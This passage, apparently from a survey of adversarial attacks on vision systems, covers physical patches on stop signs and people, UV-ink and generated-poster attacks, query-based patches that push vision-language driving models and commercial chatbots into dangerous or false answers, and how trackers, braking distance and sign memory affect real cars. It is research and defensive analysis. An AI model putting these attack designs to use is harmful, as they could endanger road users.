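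A sticker can outweigh everything else in a picture partly because it changes the pixels it covers by much more than FGSM does. In the earlier linear example, FGSM moved each value by 0.007. A patch can move the values under it by about half the brightness range on average, or 71 times as much, so in the best case it could shift the score equally far while covering only 1.4 percent of the image. A real patch has to be larger because it must work in many positions and cannot fit the weights beneath it exactly.

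The way classifiers combine evidence also helps the attacker. ResNet-50, one of the five networks in the study, ends by averaging feature values over a grid of 49 regions, which doesn't limit how strong the evidence from any one region can be. Suppose a banana adds 10 to the "banana" score in each of 12 regions, while a patch adds 60 to the "toaster" score in each of 3. The averages are 2.4 for "banana" and 3.7 for "toaster", so the network picks "toaster" even though the patch covers only a quarter of the area the banana does.

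Brown and colleagues also explain the attack by how the network is trained. A training photograph may contain several things, but its label names only one, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent. A patch can be far more prominent to the network than any real object. The researchers expected object detectors to behave differently, reporting a toaster where the patch is and still detecting the banana beside it.

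Brown and colleagues' best-known test used a printed sticker on a table. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. They supported this demonstration with a video but gave no success rate for printed patches. Their systematic tests were digital. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 photographs. It worked far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size, even on a network that had not been used to make it. They also tried the printed patch on a phone app called Demitasse, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

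### Stop signs and people

A road sign is harder to attack than a tabletop scene because the pattern has to work at many sizes as a car approaches from far away. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked stop signs with black and white stickers. They designed the stickers to work on average across real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, since a simulation can miss physical effects. To decide where to put the stickers, they first computed a change that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty for altering many pixels. The penalty concentrated the change in the sign's most vulnerable areas, and they then designed stickers for those areas.

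In the laboratory, researchers photographed a real stop sign with adversarial stickers attached, using 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 1.5 to 12 metres away. The classifier labelled it a "speed limit 45" sign every time. They also filmed the sign with a phone from a moving car, starting about 76 metres away and driving at up to 32 km/h. The attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of the frames tested, which were every tenth frame of the video. Stickers resembling ordinary graffiti succeeded in only 67 percent of the laboratory photographs. Stickers computed for a different classifier fooled it in 80 percent of the laboratory photographs and 87.5 percent of the frames tested from the road.

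Eykholt and colleagues tested the printed objects on two classifiers that they had built and had full access to, not on a car's own recognition system. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so neither classifier had to find it first. With less careful crops, the classifiers output the attacker's chosen label less often, 70 and 60 percent of the time on average, though they still output some wrong label 90 and 100 percent of the time. The margins were sometimes narrow. From one position close to the sign, the first classifier assigned a probability of 39 percent to "speed limit 45" and 30 percent to "stop".

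People vary more in appearance than stop signs do, because their clothes, size and posture differ. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch to hide any person from YOLOv2, an object detector. Such detectors give each candidate rectangle an "objectness" score, an estimate of how likely it is to contain any object. Thys and colleagues pasted the patch onto photographs of many people, with random rotation, size, noise and lighting, and adjusted it to lower the highest objectness score in each picture. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

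With the patch pasted in digitally, YOLOv2 found 26 percent of the people it had found before, compared with 87 percent for a patch of random noise, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. The result also depended on which score the patch lowered. When the patch lowered only the score for "person", YOLOv2 still detected 78 percent of people. A patch that lowered a combination of that score and the objectness score, which rates whether any object is present, ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

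Thys and colleagues also printed the patch on a board about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it. They report that it generally worked quite well when held in the right place, but give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. Brown and colleagues' prediction about detectors does not contradict this result, because the patch sits on the person it is meant to hide. Hiding someone with a patch elsewhere in the scene would be a different problem.

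### Making patches less conspicuous

Early patches were easy to notice, but many newer ones are designed to be less noticeable. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confine the pattern to the edge of a traffic sign because drivers mostly look at the middle. They report a highest success rate of just over 90 percent against sign classifiers. They also photographed printed versions from several distances and angles.

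*The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes an attack using ink that is transparent until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. The attacker can paint a sign in advance and switch the attack on for a particular car. An earlier version of the paper, *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. A program tries circles of ink with different positions, sizes, colours and opacities, and keeps adjusting them towards the ones that worked best. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

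The test used real painted signs on a closed road and the cameras of a Tesla Model Y, but the team ran the video through research models on a separate computer, not Tesla's own system. The results depend strongly on light. At 200 lux, about the level of a dim room, the ink made YOLOv3 detect a sign that was not there in 98 percent of frames and hid a real sign in 92 percent. At 3,000 lux, those rates fell to 90 and 31 percent. Yuan and colleagues state that the attack that creates a false sign works even in clear daylight, but 3,000 lux was the brightest condition in their main comparison. Another team measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine. The lamp also stood only two metres from the sign, and the speed tests stopped at 15 km/h.

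*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description, to make posters that a detector identifies as traffic signs. The prompt might describe a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. A program repeatedly adjusts the random noise from which the model builds the picture. The adjustments raise the detector's confidence that the picture shows a stop sign, while keeping the ghost and removing the word "STOP".

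This works because people and detectors rely on different features. When Ma and colleagues generated stop signs without the word "stop", 19 percent of people recognised them, but the detector reported a stop sign 82 percent of the time. Removing the red colour reduced the detector's rate to 69 percent, and removing the eight-sided shape reduced it to 62 percent. An attacker can therefore drop the word that people look for and keep much of what the detector uses. However, about a fifth of 121 participants still thought the finished posters showed a real sign.

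Ma and colleagues printed the posters at 60 by 60 cm and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across signs, angles and lighting conditions, research detectors identified the posters as the intended sign in an average of 83.3 percent of frames. The false stop sign had its lowest rate, 47.8 percent, at night. The team also fooled the sign recognition in two production cars.

Generated pictures seem to transfer between detectors better than patterns built pixel by pixel. In a digital comparison on eight detectors, an older pixel-based attack fooled the detector it was made for 98.6 percent of the time, but none of the other seven more than 20.4 percent of the time. The new posters had an average success rate of 82.7 percent across all eight, although the rate was only 42 percent on a detector called DETR. Ma and colleagues do not know why the generated pictures transfer so well. A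 picture built from recognisable shapes and colours may depend less on the quirks of a single network.

### Patches against models that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and replies in ordinary language, for example recommending that the car slow down for a pedestrian. The model has no fixed list of classes, so the attacker needs another way to measure how well a patch is working. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) compared the model's reply with a sentence they wanted it to produce, such as advice to accelerate because the road is clear. They used CLIP to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction.

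The attack used the driving model's replies instead of its gradients. Each round tested 20 random patterns. The attack added each pattern to one copy of the patch, subtracted it from another, and checked which copy brought the model's reply closer to the target. The results showed roughly which way to change the patch, and 150 rounds took about 6,000 queries.

Fernandez and colleagues tested three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, they put the patch on a bus shelter near a crossing where a pedestrian was stepping out. In the other, they put it on a motorway billboard to make the model recommend turning right into a concrete barrier. The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0 percent of frames, up from 3.8 to 6.3 percent without the attack. The errors lasted an average of 6 to 8 sampled frames in a row, or three to four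 seconds, so a system that ignored brief errors might not have filtered them out.

The bus-shelter patch took up only 5 to 7 percent of the image's width at the critical moment, and unlike Thys and colleagues' board, it did not cover the pedestrian. It could probably still work because these models give one recommendation for the whole scene, as a classifier does, so something at the side of the road can compete with the person in front of the car. But all of this happened in simulation, and the random transformations were mild, with shifts of up to five pixels and brightness changes of up to 10 percent, much less variation than a printed poster would undergo in a day outdoors.

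Other work addresses where to put the pattern. *PhysPatch* (2025) searches a driving scene for surfaces where someone could physically attach a patch, and adjusts the patch's shape to fit. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead covers a vehicle's entire surface, so the pattern stays visible from more directions.

General-purpose chatbots are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) describes an attack meant to make a model's answer incoherent or false, without aiming for a particular answer. The attack uses PGD to find a pattern that makes a small group of substitute models as uncertain as possible about each next word. The pattern can fill the image or stay within a patch. In the published examples, GPT-5 described a detailed map of central Europe that was not in the picture, and OpenAI's o3 described a subway car where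 Google's Gemini correctly reported noise. The tests on these commercial products used digital images, so the pattern did not have to work after printing or from a different viewpoint.

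## What brittleness means and how it differs from ordinary error

A classifier is brittle if it gets most ordinary images right but fails on others that are very close to them. "Close" can mean that no pixel differs by more than a small amount, or that the images are identical except for a patch. Brittleness differs from inaccuracy, such as misreading a third of clear photographs, and from limited range, which means failing only on images far from anything the classifier handles well.

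### One stop sign, five kinds of failure

A classifier with low accuracy may misread a stop sign even in a good photograph taken on a clear day. A more accurate one may still fail when conditions change. At dusk, the camera's sensor adds random noise, which moves each pixel value up or down by chance. Fog, motion blur and dirt on the lens are natural corruptions, which alter whole areas of the picture together. Distribution shift is a lasting difference between the images a model learned from and those it now receives. It happens when a carmaker fits a different camera, or sells its cars in a country where stop signs carry another word. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine.

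An attacker chooses a change to a road sign because a car's classifier fails on it, whereas fog would look the same whichever classifier the car used.

Brittleness can also appear without an attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a version of Inception v3 on noisy images. It correctly classified 57 percent of very noisy photographs, but only 10 percent of the same photographs after JPEG compression, a change people could hardly see.

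Ford and colleagues describe both kinds of test in terms of the error set, which is all the images a classifier gets wrong. A noise test measures how often randomly changing an image puts it in that set. An attack looks for the image in the set that is nearest to the original. As Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013, the set can be tiny and still lie close to almost every image, so a classifier can be both accurate and brittle.

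### Too linear, or too good at finding patterns?

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed brittleness on networks being too linear, which lets many tiny changes add up. If so, attacks should need smaller changes as images gain pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) tested this with image collections designed to isolate the effect of resolution. In one collection, going from 64 to 400 pixels a side cut the average squared change needed by a factor of 15 for any wrong answer and by a factor of 26 for one particular wrong answer. The paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks, so the result does not show that linearity is responsible. The linear account also does not predict which patterns a network will be sensitive to, or explain why the same kind of network becomes more resistant when only its training images change.

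Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks exploit patterns that really do help to classify images, though people do not use them. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if

E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] > 0

so that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose the red octagon of a stop sign gives an average of 1.0 and a faint texture gives 0.3, and an attacker can lower either by 0.5. The octagon still points to the right answer, but the texture now points to the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

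To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. They took CIFAR-10 photographs, chose a new class for each, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it that class. They then replaced the correct label with the new one, so a photograph that still plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly. Guessing would get 10 percent right, and a network trained on the original set got 95.3 percent.

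Some visible features may have leaked into the new labels, so a second version of the test matters more. In that version, each class had a fixed replacement, so all dogs might become "cats". A network that learned the visible shapes would then misclassify normal photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent, which is hard to explain unless the faint changes carried useful information about the new classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0 percent on the first and 33.4 percent on the second.

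This account also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Attacks computed on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

However, some attacks seem to use no such pattern. Crawford and colleagues tested whether changes that fooled one network also affected four others trained the same way from different random starting points. With a budget of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, 64 percent of successful attacks had little effect on the other four, which suggests that they exploited quirks of a single network. With a budget of 8, only 0.2 percent had so little effect on the others. When the team repeated the relabelling test with images designed not to transfer, the new networks learned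 almost nothing, scoring 11.3 and 7.8 percent.

There is also doubt about how meaningful the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that these patterns worked well for networks trained on labelled images but much less well for those trained without labels. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

Removing the patterns from the training images helps only partly. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used, and found that ordinary training on them produced some resistance. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the resulting network kept 42.2 percent accuracy under attack with a budget of 3, compared with 3.7 percent for an ordinary network. With a budget of 8, it kept 2.0 percent, while a network trained directly against attacks kept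 61.6 percent.

### The geometry of errors in noise

Ford and colleagues argue that nobody should be surprised to find errors close to an image, given how often networks fail in random noise. Suppose the boundary of the error set is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

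where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1 percent this is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. Distance here means the overall length of the change, not the per-pixel budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images that revealed it.

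Most of the networks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to the formula's predictions, even though real networks do not have flat boundaries. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1 percent of noisy copies received the label "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was at a distance of 31.4.

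The account predicts that a network with fewer errors in noise will also be harder to attack, and that one that is harder to attack will make fewer errors in noise. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is an exception. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier resists small changes, but in strong random noise it got 78.2 percent of digits right, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which defeats small changes without making it better at reading digits.

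Errors in noise also differ from errors on clean test images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial task in which the boundaries between classes were known exactly. Ordinary test errors were mostly near those boundaries, on images that people also found harder, whereas adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere. When the attacks could use only images that the task itself could produce, 90 percent of the adversarial errors disappeared. Most adversarial examples are therefore images that a normal test would never include, however large. Training with noise had a similar effect, which fits Ford and colleagues' account.

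### Crowded features and oversized classes

Two newer explanations look at how networks store and divide up what they learn. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting features share them, an arrangement known as superposition. Each feature is then a direction in the network's internal list of numbers, and the directions overlap. Reading off feature *j* gives

*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ)

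where *a*ⱼ is the feature's own strength, and the sum adds the strength of every other feature *i* multiplied by its overlap with *j*. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each overlap with "stop sign" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.2, the reading for "stop sign" rises by 1.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks where they could control how much features overlapped. Projected gradient descent (PGD) found nearly the same input changes that the theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had room to store every class separately, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5 to 98 percent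 as correlations in the data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement of features.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues made a vision transformer represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but that other causes exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause. In their toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness reduced superposition. In ResNet18, which classifies real photographs, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and had to measure superposition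 indirectly.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed a cat, for example, and repeated this many times. They then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, part of it will be close to any photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, but even the best had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and it does not explain why training produces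 such large regions.

These explanations mostly answer different questions, so several could be right at once. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling test is the strongest evidence for any of them because it shows that networks can learn from the attack patterns alone. It establishes that useful patterns are one cause of brittleness, though not the only one.

### Does a fooled network see differently from a person?

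People often take adversarial examples as proof that networks do not see as we do. That conclusion depends on three premises: the network is wrong about the altered image, the alteration has no effect on people, and the difference comes from how networks and people recognise objects.

We can usually be confident that the network is wrong. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered file may no longer correspond to any real scene, so they had to assume that small changes did not affect the true class. The true class of a physical stop sign is much less open to doubt.

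Adversarial changes slightly bias human choices, and not merely by making pictures harder to read, so it is not literally true that people are unaffected. In one test by Veerabadran and colleagues, people compared two versions of a picture. Both carried the same change towards a class such as "cat", but in one the change was flipped left to right, which kept its size but put it in the wrong places. People tended to pick the unflipped version as more cat-like, and the bias grew as the budget rose from 2 to 16. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can also predict the labels machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that look like television static. But guessing a machine's answer is a different task from being fooled, and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial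 features such as colour.

A weaker claim, that people are much less affected, is clearly true. Part of the reason may be that the comparison is unfair, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's. People therefore face only attacks designed for something else. Networks often withstand attacks designed for other networks too, as a vision transformer did with most FGSM images computed on ResNet-50. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment that came closer to attacking a brain directly. Researchers trained a network to imitate face-sensitive neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. The changes influenced both monkeys and people, but they were not subtle.

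The difference might also come from the eye. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so people may miss fine detail elsewhere that a network receives in full. A difference in eyesight would not show that people and networks recognise objects differently, so Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to their networks that blurred the outer parts of each image, as the eye does.

Still, the relabelling test is good evidence that networks can classify photographs using patterns that people do not notice. Networks can give decisive weight to patterns that barely influence people, so a camera system may misread a sign that a driver reads easily. This does not show that networks and people have nothing in common, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that networks relying more on shape matched people's responses better.

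### Does weakness under attack predict failure in ordinary use?

If errors on noisy images and adversarial errors belong to the same set, training a network against attacks should also help it in bad conditions. Ford and colleagues tested this with a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Such benchmarks apply noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes at increasing severity. Newer ones such as *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also add watermarks and borders. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over five severity levels.

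| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained against attacks | Trained on mild noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise (grain in poor light) | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Altered contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Training against attacks raised average accuracy on corrupted images and helped greatly with noise and some blur, but it made fog and contrast worse. In the most severe contrast test, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 55.3 percent. The attack-trained network was also about 8 points less accurate on clean images, which accounts for less than half of the 18 points it lost in fog. The rest is plausibly because fog shrinks the differences between pixels, leaving less information for a network trained to ignore small differences.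 This could be a bad trade for a car, since fog is far more common than an attack.

The link with noise can help identify ineffective defences. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had looked effective only because of gradient masking. None improved accuracy in random noise, so a noise test, which takes little computation, would have raised suspicion early. But the MNIST exception means that a poor result in noise does not prove that a defence has failed.

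Large models trained on huge image collections have since become much better at handling natural corruption. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error score of 19.6 (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, compared with 30.0 for SigLIP 2, another recent large model. Veerabadran and colleagues note that some large networks now outperform people on certain kinds of noise, though they still make different mistakes than people do.

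The results against commercial models show that this progress has not removed the weakness to attacks. Salvatore and colleagues also adjusted random noise until CLIP gave it a score of at least 0.6 as a match for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom". The images still looked like noise to people, but they scored higher than real photographs, which typically score about 0.3 against simple descriptions. The method worked just as well when the phrase was replaced with a meaningless string of letters.

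Training a large model against attacks does not always help it classify difficult natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, to test a version of CLIP trained this way. The model classified 34.17 percent of the photographs correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP.

High accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict accuracy on degraded ones. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN in six areas of use. ALIGN was the most accurate on clean images, but very little noise, with no attacker involved, reduced its accuracy in recognising people almost to chance. CLIP was the most stable overall, although SigLIP lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy in medical diagnosis and factory inspection. A ranking from one area of use may therefore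 not hold in another.

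## When a fooled classifier makes a vehicle fail

A driving system processes each camera frame in several steps before it brakes or shows the driver a symbol on the dashboard. Its software turns the frame into a list of detected objects, links that list to earlier ones, may compare it with other sensors or a map, and plans a speed. Each step after detection can correct an error or make it worse. An attack on a stop sign therefore succeeds at the model level when the detector misses the sign in a frame, but succeeds at the system level only if the car crosses the stop line.

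### Tracking objects from frame to frame

Detectors sometimes miss an object in one frame and find it again in the next, even when nobody attacks them. Driving systems therefore include a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames into a track. The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found the object in *H* frames in a row, and deletes the track only after *R* frames in a row without a detection. During a gap, it predicts the object's position from its last known position and speed.

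Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) calculated what this means for an attacker in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. With recommended settings for a 30-frame-per-second camera, *H* is 6 and *R* is 60. To erase a stop sign that the car is already tracking, a patch must fool the detector for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. If frames were independent, even a patch that works on 98 percent of them would succeed on all 60 only about 30 percent of the time. In the best road test at that time, the patch worked on 72 percent of frames.

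However, a tracker can make a brief error last longer. Jia and colleagues designed patches that make the detector miss the car in front and report a box of similar shape slightly to one side. The tracker matches this box to the car's existing track, giving the car a false sideways speed. Once the detector recovers, the real car may be too far from its predicted position to rejoin its track. The false track then continues for up to 60 frames, and the real car stays off the list until the detector has found it in 6 frames in a row. In clips of recorded driving, the attack nearly always worked when it fooled three frames in a row, while erasing the car for three frames without adding the shifted box worked at most 25 percent of the time.

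The false track is more worrying than the real car's disappearance, because a parked car could seem to pull out and stay in the way for two seconds, long enough to cause hard braking. The real car disappears for only a fifth of a second. A vehicle at 35 mph travels about 3 metres in that time, so a crash from that alone seems unlikely. Jia and colleagues worked on recorded video, so they could not observe how a car would respond.

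### Why distance matters

An attack that hides a stop sign has to last until the car is too close to stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks do this. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. They put these rates into a driving simulator. If an attack had worked on 60 percent of frames at some distance, the simulator deleted 60 percent of the detections there. The rest of the driving system was a standard tracker and parts of two real systems, Baidu's Apollo and OpenPilot.

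The most effective of the five attacks fooled its detector on 71 percent of frames, and the average was about 45 percent, but none made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked best at long range, where the sign is small in the picture, and often failed closer up. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the attacked sign in 90 percent of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

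Wang and colleagues then designed attacks that took the whole car into account. Earlier attackers had trained their patches equally on signs of all sizes. But a sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *Lf*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, so at a steady speed the number of frames showing it at a given size is proportional to 1/*s*². The camera records about four times as many frames with the sign near 40 pixels wide as near 80. Wang and colleagues trained their patches on sizes in these proportions. They left out distances at which the car could no longer stop and distances at which the detector could barely find a normal sign.

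The table shows the effect on one attack against the detector YOLOv5. The upper rows give the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| | Original patch | Redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m from the sign | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |
| Runs at 35 mph in which the car ran the stop sign | 0% | 100% |

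The redesign raised the attack's average success across all distances from 41 to 62 percent, with most of the gain just before the 20-metre point, where a car at 35 mph has to start braking. Violations rose from zero to about 70 percent of runs across the detectors and speeds compared. At 25 mph, the car needs only about 10 metres to stop, and even a further improved patch caused a violation in just one run out of ten.

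The finding that published attacks had no effect also depends on how hard the car can brake. Stopping within 20 metres from 35 mph requires a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needed about 36 metres to stop. The original patch then caused violations in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with those of Autoware, another driving system. Apollo's tracker deletes a track after 6 missed frames and Autoware's after 5, far fewer than the 60 in Jia and colleagues' calculation.

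Even without the redesign, one published attack, a patterned T-shirt meant to hide pedestrians from detectors, led to collisions in 47 percent of simulated runs. The redesign raised this to 82 percent. All these attackers had full access to the detector, though, and the tests did not use a real car.

### Attacks on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, the same research group (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) attacked the sign recognition of four commercially sold car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not say which models they tested, but chose them from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

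The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP2, SIB and FTE. They had no access to the cars' own software, so they computed each attack on two openly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This produced six versions of the attack, which they tested on five functions, for 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove towards a printed stop sign or 25 mph sign three times, in sunshine on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign, or as it passes a speed limit sign, where the new limit begins.

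All the cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign in all three runs, so the attacks had a 100 percent success rate against that function of that car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between detectors in the original papers.

Success in the original papers also did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had transferred 89.8 percent of the time and fooled a commercial car in its authors' test, but it failed in every run here. RP2 had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time and produced one of the two successes. Wang and colleagues reported the results to the manufacturers.

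With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 63 percent of the time would still fail all three runs about 5 percent of the time. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars, at least in the conditions of the test. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because it counts every car sold by the five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and assumes that one model can represent a whole brand.

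### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues discovered a feature they call spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until the car passes that spot, however long this takes. To test for it, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time. An ordinary tracker would typically have dropped it within three seconds.

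With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability *p*₁ at the first moment, *p*₂ at the second and so on, and the moments are independent, then

P(hiding succeeds) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₘ)

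Suppose there are 20 such moments. A hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time at each moment has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of working at all 20. An appearing attack that works only 10 percent of the time at each moment has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, of working at least once. An appearing attack can therefore be far more dangerous than a hiding attack even if it is much less reliable at each moment.

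Real moments are not independent, because the patch, the light and the detector stay much the same from one frame to the next. If the 20 moments form four groups of five that always succeed or fail together, the hiding attack's chance rises to 66 percent and the appearing attack's falls to 34 percent. If all 20 succeed or fail together, the chances are 90 and 10 percent, and memory makes no difference. This correlation therefore makes hiding a sign easier and faking one harder.

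An attack's success may also vary with distance in the same way on every approach. A hiding attack that always works at 18 of the 20 moments and always fails at the other two has an average success rate of 90 percent, but it never hides the sign from a car with this kind of memory. An attack that hides the sign on nine approaches out of ten has the same average over frames.

If a patch had a 90 percent chance of fooling the car at each of 20 independent moments, three complete successes in a row would happen only about once in 550 tries. Two combinations achieved this in the car tests, so either those patches fooled the car almost perfectly or its errors were strongly correlated.

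The tests may also have made the cars look safer than they would be on a road, because they took place at only 5 mph, the parking structure's speed limit. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If the system has one chance per second to store the sign, an attack that has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign each time would hide it throughout 10 percent of slow approaches and 73 percent of fast ones.

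Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to measurements of printed signs, using normal road speeds and memory times of up to one second. For attackers with full access to the detector, the estimated success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent for RP2, from 47.5 to 5.2 percent for FTE, and from 87.1 to 45.1 percent for SIB. For attacks transferred to other detectors, the average fell from 39.1 to 12.6 percent.

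The opposite happened with appearing attacks. When the attacker had full access, the hiding version of SIB seemed about three times as effective as the appearing version if judged frame by frame. With memory included, the appearing version was more effective, at 87.6 percent against 45.1 percent. The gap was wider for transferred attacks, at 64.2 percent against 12.4 percent. These estimates multiply probabilities as if the moments were independent, so correlation would probably narrow the gap.

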